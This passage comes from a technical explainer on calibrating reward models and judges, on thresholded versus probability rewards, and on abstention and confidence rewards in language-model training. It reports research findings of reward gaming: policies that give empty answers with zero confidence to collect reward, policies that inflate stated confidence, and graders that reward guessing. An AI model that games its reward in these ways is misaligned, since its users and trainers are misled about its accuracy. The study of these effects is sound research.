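*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) instead uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. When a model learns each quantile separately, the quantiles can cross, so that the 90% quantile is lower than the 80% one. For single numbers, the best way to transform the distribution keeps the values in order, so the method learns one non-decreasing function that gives every quantile. The function also depends on the reward model's internal state. With the same Qwen reward model, this method reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for the paper's own version of quantile regression.

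The comparison isn't quite even because Ma and colleagues took the mean of the predicted distribution for optimal transport but the median for quantile regression. Suppose that 60% of a group of similar-looking partial solutions are certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. The median success probability is 1, but only the mean, 0.6, is calibrated. The MATH500 figures for both methods also include questions used for fitting. Large errors remained on AIME, where optimal transport reduced the ECE for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 0.77 to 0.42. With a different reward model, ReasonEval-7B, optimal transport raised the Brier score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to MATH500 from 0.14 to 0.22. Ma and colleagues warn that their method can't recover useful probabilities from a reward model that ranks solutions unreliably.

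### Asking a judge for its probability

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared two ways of getting probabilities from a judge on 490 pairs of answers. In one, the judge chose "A" or "B", and the probabilities came from the tokens for the two letters. In the other, the judge wrote the probability that A was better.

| Range of stated probability | Written: average | Written: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
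|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

Written probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.12 on average, and token probabilities by 0.27. These averages weight all five bins equally, whereas ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ECE was probably higher than 0.27. The written probabilities were informative mainly below 0.2 and above 0.8, because between those values a higher probability didn't reliably mean that A was more likely to be better.

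Landesberg's explanation is that a judge asked for a single letter is confident even when it is wrong, while asking for a probability makes it consider its uncertainty. Sharpening from fine-tuning could also contribute. The test is small, and Landesberg doesn't name the judge. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in two judges they tested before training. For Gemma-2-9B, the ECE was 0.129 with token probabilities, 0.118 with written probabilities and 0.087 when the judge reasoned before writing one. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.210, 0.185 and 0.169.

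The confidence intervals a judge writes can still be too narrow. In another of Landesberg's tests, only 74% of a judge's 95% confidence intervals for its scores contained the reference score.

Landesberg's main experiment tests how well a model distinguishes better from worse answers to the same prompt, which a pooled calibration measure can miss. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts, because 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Rounding was part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

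### Training for calibrated probabilities

Instead of extracting a probability from a judge, one can train a model to produce one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier with 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer matches a reference, using about a million examples and the two-outcome log score as the loss. Its probabilities were reasonably calibrated before temperature scaling and almost perfectly calibrated after scaling with T = 1.75. Scaling turns 0.99 into 0.93, so the classifier's most confident predictions had been too confident. Its accuracy barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, which suggests that few answers had intermediate probabilities.

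This task is easier than most reward models' tasks, because the classifier is given the correct answer. Its labels also came from another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the answers the annotators checked. With 2.5% disagreement, we can't use those labels to test whether answers scored 0.99 are correct 99% of the time.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) left the judge unchanged and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the judge's internal state. They trained it to minimize the Brier score for predicting whether the judge's verdict was correct. On new pairs from the same dataset, where one answer in each pair was objectively correct, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.025 with the probe, 0.131 with its written confidence, and 0.202 when it voted ten times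 and the size of the majority served as its confidence. The probe needs only one judgement per pair, so it takes about a tenth of the computation that voting does.

Li and colleagues trained the judge itself to read a prompt and two answers, A and B, and write a probability *p* that B is better. The label is 1 if a rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. The Brier reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty, and the log reward is the log penalty with its sign reversed. An output without a readable probability gets the lowest possible reward. One label per pair is enough, as in Bradley–Terry training. The judge loses reward if its probability varies between attempts. If 60% of raters prefer B, a judge that writes 0.5 half the time and 0.7 half the time earns 0.01 less on average under the Brier reward than one that always writes 0.6.

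The training set contained 50,000 pairs with one label each. The labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which Li and colleagues prompted with randomly chosen personas to imitate a varied population of raters. The table shows the results on 1,000 further pairs with ten such labels each:

| Judge and method | ECE | Brier score | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, written probability, untrained | 0.118 | 0.162 | 78% |
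| Gemma-2-9B, token probability with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 0.088 | 0.095 | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B, log reward | 0.114 | 0.117 | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, written probability, untrained | 0.185 | 0.228 | 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, token probability with temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.165 | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier reward | 0.102 | 0.110 | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, log reward | 0.147 | 0.147 | 82% |

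For Qwen, training with the Brier reward improved both calibration and agreement. For Gemma, temperature scaling achieved a slightly lower ECE with far less compute, but training gave better discrimination, as reflected in the Brier score and agreement. Training also made verdicts less sensitive to answer order. When Li and colleagues swapped A and B, Qwen gave consistent verdicts on only 50% of pairs before training and 90% after training with the Brier reward.

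Gemma, the better of the two Brier-trained judges, was still often wrong about individual pairs. Its probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 0.28 against the share of the ten votes. Its ECE was much smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel in ECE.

Li and colleagues also compared this method with supervised training on the same total number of labels, spread over 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The Brier reward gave better results, which they attribute to the greater variety of prompts. But the comparison changed both the training method and the distribution of labels, so it can't separate their effects. They also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three humans. The Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. These figures measure only the judges' verdicts, so they don't show whether the probabilities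 were calibrated to human preferences.

Li and colleagues used GRPO, whose standard group normalization can interfere with a proper scoring rule. Suppose that a judge's attempts at one pair all give probabilities close to *p*, while the true share of raters who prefer B is *q*. Raising the probability by a small amount *d* increases the Brier reward by about 2(1 − *p*)*d* if the label is 1 and lowers it by about 2*pd* if the label is 0. Averaged over labels, these effects cancel when *p* = *q*, as they should. But dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the factors (1 − *p*) and *p*, so the two labels push the probability in opposite directions with equal strength. If *q* is above 0.5, the average push is upwards whatever *p* is, and the judge learns to write probabilities near 1, as it would if the reward were based on absolute error. Subtracting the mean without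 dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem. The published results don't show how much the problem affected these judges.

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in calibration comes from what the model was trained to predict and what information it receives. The BERT-as-a-Judge classifier was trained with a proper scoring rule on labels of the same kind as the test labels, and its input included the reference answer. The process reward model had to predict a solver's success without any information about that solver. A fine-tuned judge's token probabilities come from a model whose later training rewarded its answers and not its confidence.

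Which method is better calibrated can also depend on how difficult the test is. Radharapu and colleagues tried their probes on two datasets that they hadn't used for training. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.077 with the probe and 0.145 with written confidence. On the easier RewardBench, written confidence had the lower ECE for all eight judges. The gap was largest for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge, which had an ECE of 0.007 with written confidence and 0.190 with the probe. The judges were usually right on RewardBench, so their usual high confidence was close to their accuracy, while the probes' confidence was too low. A judge that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of zero on a test where it is right 95% of the time and 0.35 on one where it is right 60% of the time. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence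 that a judge's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

Differences in measurement make it risky to compare figures from separate papers. Park and colleagues tested the same reward model as Ma and colleagues, with the same solvers and benchmarks, but reported lower ECEs before any correction: 0.28 versus 0.44 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, and 0.51 versus 0.77 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME. Ma and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which might come from a different selection of partial solutions. Both papers find severe overestimation, but the size of the error is uncertain.

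### Two other meanings of "calibrated reward"

Some papers use "calibrated" for rewards that aren't meant to match the frequency of good answers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's calibrated reward as the probability that it scores higher than an answer to the same prompt from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. A tie counts as half. If the reference policy's answers are the eight scored from 0.97 to 0.05, the answer with 0.62 scores higher than three, ties with itself and scores lower than four, so its calibrated reward is 3.5/8, or 0.44. The top answer gets 0.94, and would still get 0.94 if all eight scores were ten times lower.

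This reward depends only on rank, so it removes the unknown constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores. It also removes all information about whether the answers are good. The reference policy's answers average 0.5 on every prompt, even if all of them are bad, and a threshold of 0.5 passes roughly the better half of them. Ranks suit Balashankar and colleagues' purpose of training policies for use with procedures such as best-of-N. When they transformed the calibrated reward further, their policies' win rates under these procedures were 3–8% better than those of other methods.

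Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models score some language models' answers higher than human preferences justify. To calibrate the reward models, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one should beat the other, and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Zhu and colleagues added a constant to the scores of an overrated model's answers so that its average win probability against a reference model matched the Elo prediction. They then used the adjusted scores to decide which answer in each pair was better, and retrained the reward model on those choices.

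The retraining raised the average accuracy of the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 69.9% to 71.5% on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 70.0% after retraining on the same pairs without the adjustment. A reward model with little initial bias didn't improve. The adjustment corrects one average over many prompts, so it doesn't make the probabilities for individual answers reliable. A reward model could match an expected win rate of 64% by giving the first model a 64% chance on every prompt, or by giving it a 100% chance on 64% of prompts and 0% on the rest, even if it chose the wrong prompts.

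## How a threshold changes what a model is paid to do

Suppose a developer has calibrated probabilities and must decide which answers to pass. Passing a good answer gains *b*, passing a bad one loses *c*, and failing an answer gains or loses nothing. Passing an answer that has probability *p* of being good is then worth, on average,

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is positive when *p* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*), so the developer should use that value as the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. The threshold is 0.5 if the two are equal, 0.8 if the loss is four times the gain, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain.

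The rule depends on the probabilities being accurate near the threshold. Suppose passing a good answer gains 1 and passing a bad one loses 4, which puts the threshold at 0.8. If the reward model scores a group of answers at 0.85 but only 65% of them are good, the developer passes them expecting to gain 0.25 on each and instead loses 0.75. Errors that don't move a score across the threshold are harmless. For example, answers that score 0.97 but are good 90% of the time should pass anyway. A developer who will only need one threshold can do without calibration by trying several cut-offs on labelled answers and keeping the best. Calibration across the whole range matters when the gain or loss might change.

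In the example of eight answers, a threshold of 0.5 passed five. If the developer later decides that a bad answer does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the answer scored 0.62 should fail, because passing it loses 0.90 on average. A developer who stored the probabilities can apply the new threshold at once, but one who stored only the verdicts must rerun the reward model to find out which to change, because all five passing answers are recorded as 1.

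### How a threshold can reverse the ranking of two policies

The cost rule deals with answers that already exist. In training, the policy changes its answers in response to the reward, and a verdict reward gives it nothing for improving an answer that already passes. Consider two policies with calibrated scores:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an answer is good | Always 0.55 | 0.95 half the time, 0.35 otherwise |
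| Average verdict reward at a threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average probability reward | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Good answers per 1,000 | 550 | 650 |

Policy B gives more good answers, but policy A receives twice the verdict reward. Training on these verdicts would push B towards A, because raising an answer from 0.35 to 0.55 adds a full point, while lowering one from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the reward unchanged.

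Policy A is still worse than policy B when failed answers are discarded. If good and bad answers matter equally, 0.5 is the correct threshold, and 1,000 answers from A include 550 good and 450 bad, for a net gain of 100. Policy B passes only 500 answers, but 475 are good and 25 are bad, for a net gain of 450. The threshold is the right rule for deciding which answers to use, but the share of answers that pass is a poor measure of the policy.

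Moving the threshold changes which policy wins. Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.55 favours A, and any threshold between 0.55 and 0.95 favours B. A high threshold can also favour the worse policy. At 0.9, B would beat a policy whose answers all had a 0.75 chance of being good, although that policy is better. A low threshold rewards consistency, while a high one rewards occasional excellent answers, however bad the rest are. Averaging the verdict reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 removes both distortions and gives the probability reward, because an answer with probability *p* clears a share *p* of those thresholds.

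A sampled verdict also avoids the distortion. Its expected value is *p*, so A earns 0.55 and B earns 0.65 on average, although individual rewards are noisier. Russo (2026) makes the same distinction in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, which studies training a policy to imitate its own successful answers. If the developer labels each answer a success at random, with probability equal to its score, then maximizing the success rate also maximizes the expected score. If the developer uses a threshold instead, the success rate is only a proxy for the expected score.

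The proxy can still be useful, because it may separate good choices from bad ones more sharply. Russo proved that the expected gain from a threshold, divided by the gain from sampled verdicts, equals

(relative spread of pass rates / relative spread of expected scores) × correlation between the two.

Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, taken across the policy's possible choices. A threshold helps if it increases the relative spread by more than it reduces the correlation.

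Russo illustrates this with 100 options that the policy at first chooses equally often. One option has scores that cluster around 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but most of their scores are close to 0 or 1. If all 99 have a shape from the middle of Russo's range, one round of imitation gives these results:

| Rule for success | The best option succeeds | Each other option succeeds | Average score after imitation |
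|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled verdict | 90% | 50% | 0.507 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| Threshold of 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

The average before imitation is 0.504. A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the improvement, because the best option nearly always clears it and the others usually don't. A threshold of 0.99 makes the policy worse, because only the volatile options reach it regularly. Russo's own simulation shows the same pattern, with large gains at moderately high thresholds and losses at higher ones.

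### Thresholds in use

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. A video model simulates the robot's attempts. A reward model with four billion parameters takes 16 frames of each attempt as input and outputs the probability of a "yes" answer to whether the robot completed its instruction. The robot's policy learns to imitate simulated attempts with a probability above 0.8, along with successful real ones.

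Guo and colleagues chose this method because the reward model was too optimistic when they asked it directly for a yes or no. They labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared their labels with its direct answers:

| | Reward model: yes | Reward model: no |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 15 | 7 |
| Robot failed | 8 | 10 |

Eight of the 18 failed attempts were wrongly passed, a false positive rate of 44%. About a third of the attempts that passed were therefore failures. The 0.8 threshold reportedly reduced false positives substantially on the same 40 attempts. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the original rate is wide, from about 25% to 66%.

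A threshold of 0.8 is right if imitating a failed attempt does four times as much harm as imitating a successful one does good. Guo and colleagues give no such ratio, but a high threshold is reasonable when attempts are easy to generate. They generated 500 simulated attempts per task, so they lost little by wrongly discarding a success. Over two rounds, the robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when it imitated only real successes. They didn't train policies with different thresholds, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the threshold.

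Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, used a much lower cut-off for a different purpose. Its developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On ordinary prompts, the reward was the helpfulness score unless the safety score fell below 0.15, when the safety score was used instead. On the labelled test set the developers used to choose this cut-off, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers. Choosing a cut-off this way doesn't require the score to be a calibrated probability, but if the relative harm of missing an unsafe answer and flagging a safe one changes, the developers need the labelled answers again to choose a new cut-off.

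A single threshold for every prompt can also be too low for easy prompts and too high for hard ones. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, derive the ideal cut-off for a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength β. Compared with the starting model, the best policy raises the probability of an output only if its reward exceeds

β log(average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's outputs).

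Suppose β is 0.1, and the starting model's answers score 0.9 or 0.7 equally often on an easy prompt and 0.3 or 0.1 equally often on a hard one. The ideal cut-off is then 0.84 for the easy prompt and 0.24 for the hard one. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, every answer to the easy prompt passes and every answer to the hard one fails, so under group normalization neither prompt provides any training signal.

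The average in this formula covers every possible output, so it is impractical to calculate for an image generator. Bai, Lei and colleagues therefore use the median score in their data as a single cut-off for all prompts, and give more weight to outputs that score far from it. This worked better than earlier methods in their experiments. However, a median cut-off passes about half of the outputs even if all of them are bad, so it can't replace a threshold based on costs.

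### Guessing and abstention

The policies above answer every prompt, but a language model can also say that it doesn't know. If that response earns a reward of 0, a probability reward is higher for any answer with some chance of being good, and a verdict reward is never lower. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns a higher probability reward than if it had said it didn't know.

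*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. The argument concerns tests, but it applies equally to training rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers this way. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

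The remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. A model with confidence *q* in its answer then expects to earn

*q* − (1 − *q*)*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *q* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 0.9. This is the cost rule again, with *b* = 1 and *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), except that the policy now makes the decision instead of the developer.

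The paper also proposes stating *t* in the prompt. This lets one model adjust its behaviour to each penalty, and an evaluator can check whether its error rate changes as it should. If the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model is best at every value, because a cautious model will do better at some values and a less cautious one at others.

The penalty discourages guessing only if the reward tracks correctness. Suppose a reward model passes answers above 0.5, and the developer sets the penalty for failing at 9, which is meant to restrict the policy to answers with at least a 90% chance of being right. Policy A's answers all have a probability of 0.55, so they always pass, and it should answer every time. With sampled verdicts, or with a reward of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), policy A would lose an average of 3.5 points per answer and should abstain.

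Giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining creates the same incentive without negative numbers. But group normalization can distort this scheme. If one of eight attempts abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether *t* is 0.1 or 0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A correct answer among seven wrong ones gets the same advantage. On hard prompts, training may therefore reinforce abstaining as strongly as it would a correct answer. *UCPO*, a training method presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, addresses a bias in these advantages by normalizing uncertain answers separately. It also adjusts the reward for uncertainty during training, based on the prompt's difficulty and the policy's progress.

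### Rewards for stated confidence

Abstention reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. A policy that states its confidence as a number lets each user apply a threshold that suits their own costs. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a policy to give an answer and a confidence *q*, and reward it with

*Y* − (*q* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier penalty. A confident correct answer earns 1, a confident wrong one earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

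One might worry that the policy would deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence, since these incur no Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the Brier score is strictly proper, so the best confidence for any given answer is its true probability *p* of being correct. With *q* = *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

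This rises with *p*, so the policy gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

The proof doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. With the log penalty, the expected reward for answering with honest confidence is *p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which falls below zero when *p* is less than about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero, so it scores better than an honest attempt when *p* is that low. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the policy sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The policy trained with the log penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was zero. The policy trained with the Brier penalty was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

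Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the policy would often have to be uncertain. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the average over six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
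|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness and log penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

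The Brier penalty greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The log penalty didn't cause a collapse on these questions, so the failure in the game is possible but not inevitable. The comparison with abstention is a little unfair, because the abstention policy had never learned to state a confidence and was tested with a prompt that didn't allow it to abstain. When Damani and colleagues continued training the policy trained for correctness with the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

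Training on mathematics gave a less clear advantage. The Brier penalty reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The results also varied between models. On HotpotQA, the ECE for OLMo-2-7B was 0.09 with the Brier penalty and 0.38 without it, but for the newer Qwen3-8B it was 0.23 and 0.36. Errors on unfamiliar questions remained large in absolute terms. *ConfTuner* uses fine-tuning for the same purpose, with a version of the Brier score adapted to the tokens in which a model states its confidence.

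The theorem covers the choice between answers to one prompt. Over many prompts, the reward can favour a less accurate policy whose successes are easier to predict. Suppose policy A has a 0.70 chance of being correct on every prompt, while policy B has a 0.95 chance on half the prompts and a 0.35 chance on the rest. If both report these probabilities accurately, B earns an average reward of 0.51 and A earns 0.49, although B is right only 65% of the time. Accuracy fell only slightly in these experiments, which suggests that the effect was minor there.

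Damani and colleagues determined correctness by comparing each answer with a known one. If a learned reward model supplies *Y* instead, the policy learns to predict the reward model's output, so it matters whether verdicts are thresholded or sampled. Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, *Y* is always 1, and the policy gets the most reward by stating 100% confidence. With sampled verdicts, it gets the most reward by stating 62%. A threshold would therefore teach the policy to be overconfident even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated.

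### Reward models that favour confident wording

A reward model can also encourage overconfidence without any threshold. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to pairs of answers from RewardBench. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models clearly preferred the one with a confidence of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, whether the benchmark marked that answer as the better or the worse of its pair. They also chose the worse answer in a pair much more often when it stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence.

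A policy trained on such scores can raise its reward by stating more confidence, without improving its answers. This fits Leng and colleagues' finding that models stated higher confidence after training on human preferences. They point out that the data used to train reward models rarely include stated confidence, so a reward model can learn little about when high confidence is justified.

They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer that state different levels of confidence, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model unchanged but removes the stated confidence before scoring. If the score is at least as high as a running average of past scores, the training code adds an amount that grows with the stated confidence and is negative when that confidence is below one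 half. Otherwise, it subtracts the same amount.

Both remedies lowered calibration error while keeping accuracy similar or improving it. With Llama-3-8B, retraining the reward model reduced ECE by 6.4 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. However, the running-average method adjusts the reward linearly with stated confidence, as absolute error does, so the policy's expected reward is highest when it states either 0 or 10. The running average is also a threshold on relative quality, so if most of the policy's answers are bad, a wrong answer can beat the average and receive a bonus for confidence.

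## Which reward gives the better training signal

Suppose raters disagree about whether an answer is good, and a randomly chosen rater would label it good with probability *p*. Let *Y* be that rater's label, 1 or 0, and let *s* be the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make the answer more probable. If the label is the reward, the update is *Ys*, which averages to *ps* over raters. A reward model that outputs exactly *p* produces the update *ps* every time, so it gives the same expected update without the randomness of the label.

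The variance of a single label is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for *p* = 0.5 and 0.03 for *p* = 0.97. Over many answers, the variance of the labels splits into two parts:

variance of *Y* = variance of *p* + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

For the eight answers scored from 0.97 to 0.05, the labels have a total variance of 0.228, of which 0.106 comes from differences in *p* between the answers and 0.122 is noise. More than half of the variance in the labels is therefore chance, and 71% of that noise comes from the answers scored 0.62, 0.48 and 0.30. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the argument, because the mean of the labels is on average the mean of the probabilities. Using *p* instead of the labels replaces a random quantity with its average, which statisticians call Rao–Blackwellization.

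The argument that replacing verdicts with probabilities reduces noise without changing the expected update requires a probability that is right for each individual answer, which is much stronger than ordinary calibration. If correctness is a fact, as in mathematics, the true probability is always 0 or 1, so only a reward model that is never wrong meets this requirement, and there is no label noise for it to remove. But the argument always applies to verdicts sampled from the judge's probability, because their expected value is that probability. This is true even if the judge is badly calibrated, in which case the policy also learns the judge's mistakes more efficiently.

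A thresholded verdict has no label noise either, but it has a constant error. An answer with a probability of 0.62 always earns 1, which is 0.38 too much, and averaging over more samples doesn't remove the error.

If the reward model is calibrated only on average, its rewards still contain no label noise, but the expected update can be wrong. Among answers that all receive the score *v*,

E[*Ys*] = *v* E[*s*] + Cov(*Y*, *s*),

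and the probability reward supplies only the first term. Take the earlier example of a reward model that gives 0.8 to long and short answers alike, when 65% of the long ones and 95% of the short ones are good. With a baseline of 0.8, the labels average −0.15 for long answers and +0.15 for short ones, so training on labels would make short answers more common. The probability reward is 0.8 for both and has no such effect. An error shared by all the answers to a prompt is harmless, because the baseline removes it.

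### A test with several human replies

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of averaging with human replies instead of a reward model. They trained language models to recommend films in response to Reddit requests, which had drawn an average of 5.3 replies each. For each request, the model wrote eight lists of 20 titles. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one reply at random and rewards the titles in that reply. The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of comparisons, all eight lists received the same reward.

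When Rank-GRPO's advantages were averaged over all the replies, the policy's lists contained 0.93 percentage points more of the titles that people had named (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04). In another experiment, the reward was averaged over one, two, four or all of the replies, and performance on validation data rose with the share of noise removed, by 1.4 points in total.

The recommended method, ReMaRk, gives a title a reward of 1 if any reply named it and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a very low threshold on the share of replies. It also samples every request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO samples a request once for each reply. ReMaRk matched Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step result in 25–53% as many steps. Rewarding each title with the share of replies that named it gave practically the same result as ReMaRk, with a difference of 0.08 points, well within the margin of error. Using all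 the replies mattered much more than whether the final reward was a fraction or a verdict.

The advantage shrank with longer training. When Li, Jiang and colleagues trained both methods until neither improved, ReMaRk was never significantly worse, but in several comparisons it was no better. This fits the derivation, since removing noise speeds up learning without changing what the policy is learning.

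### Normalized updates for the eight answers

The derivation assumes that both rewards are on the same fixed scale, but group normalization divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. For the eight answers, the probabilities have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.325. The verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
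|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Advantage, probability reward | +0.98 | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.77 | −0.09 | −0.52 | −1.08 | −1.85 |
| Advantage, verdict reward | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

Answer 5 is slightly worse than the group average, so the probability reward makes the model slightly less likely to produce it. The verdict reward reinforces answer 5 as strongly as answer 1, although answer 5 is more than twelve times as likely to be bad. The advantages of answers 5 and 6 differ by 2.07 under verdicts and by 0.43 under probabilities. Verdicts also give answer 6, which is nearly as likely to be good as bad, the same reward as answer 8, which is almost certainly bad.

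The two sets of advantages have a correlation of 0.89. If the probabilities are right, one set of labels from randomly chosen raters would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with them. In a single update, a verdict from a good reward model can thus be a better guide than a true but noisy label. Over many updates, the errors in the labels average out, but the verdict gives answer 5 too much credit every time.

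### When every verdict is the same

Verdicts stop providing information once a policy reliably clears the threshold. If each answer has a 90% chance of passing, all the answers in a group of eight pass in 0.9⁸ = 43% of groups, and every advantage in those groups is zero. At a pass rate of 99%, this happens in 92% of groups. Larger groups make it less common. With 32 answers per prompt, as in GLM-5's training, the figures are 3% and 72%.

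Those figures assume that every prompt has the same pass rate, but differences between prompts make unanimous groups more common. If a policy always passes nine prompts out of ten and never passes the tenth, its pass rate is 90% and every group is unanimous. Answers can also pass without being good. The earlier policy's answers all scored 0.55, so they always clear a threshold of 0.5, and verdicts provide no training signal for improving them.

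Hard prompts cause the same problem when every attempt fails. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem and a program that returned pass or fail. In about 70% of steps every attempt failed, so the reward and loss were exactly zero. Verma had decided to stop the run, but then noticed that the average reward in the other steps was 0.48 and the model was learning from them. The average reward alone doesn't show whether a policy has stopped learning for lack of signal or has reached its limit, so Verma recommends also logging how often all the attempts at a problem get the same reward.

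Developers can discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward and sample new ones, but they still spend compute on the discarded answers. When Li, Jiang and colleagues added this resampling to Rank-GRPO, it improved the results only slightly and tripled the time per training step.

### When the probabilities barely differ

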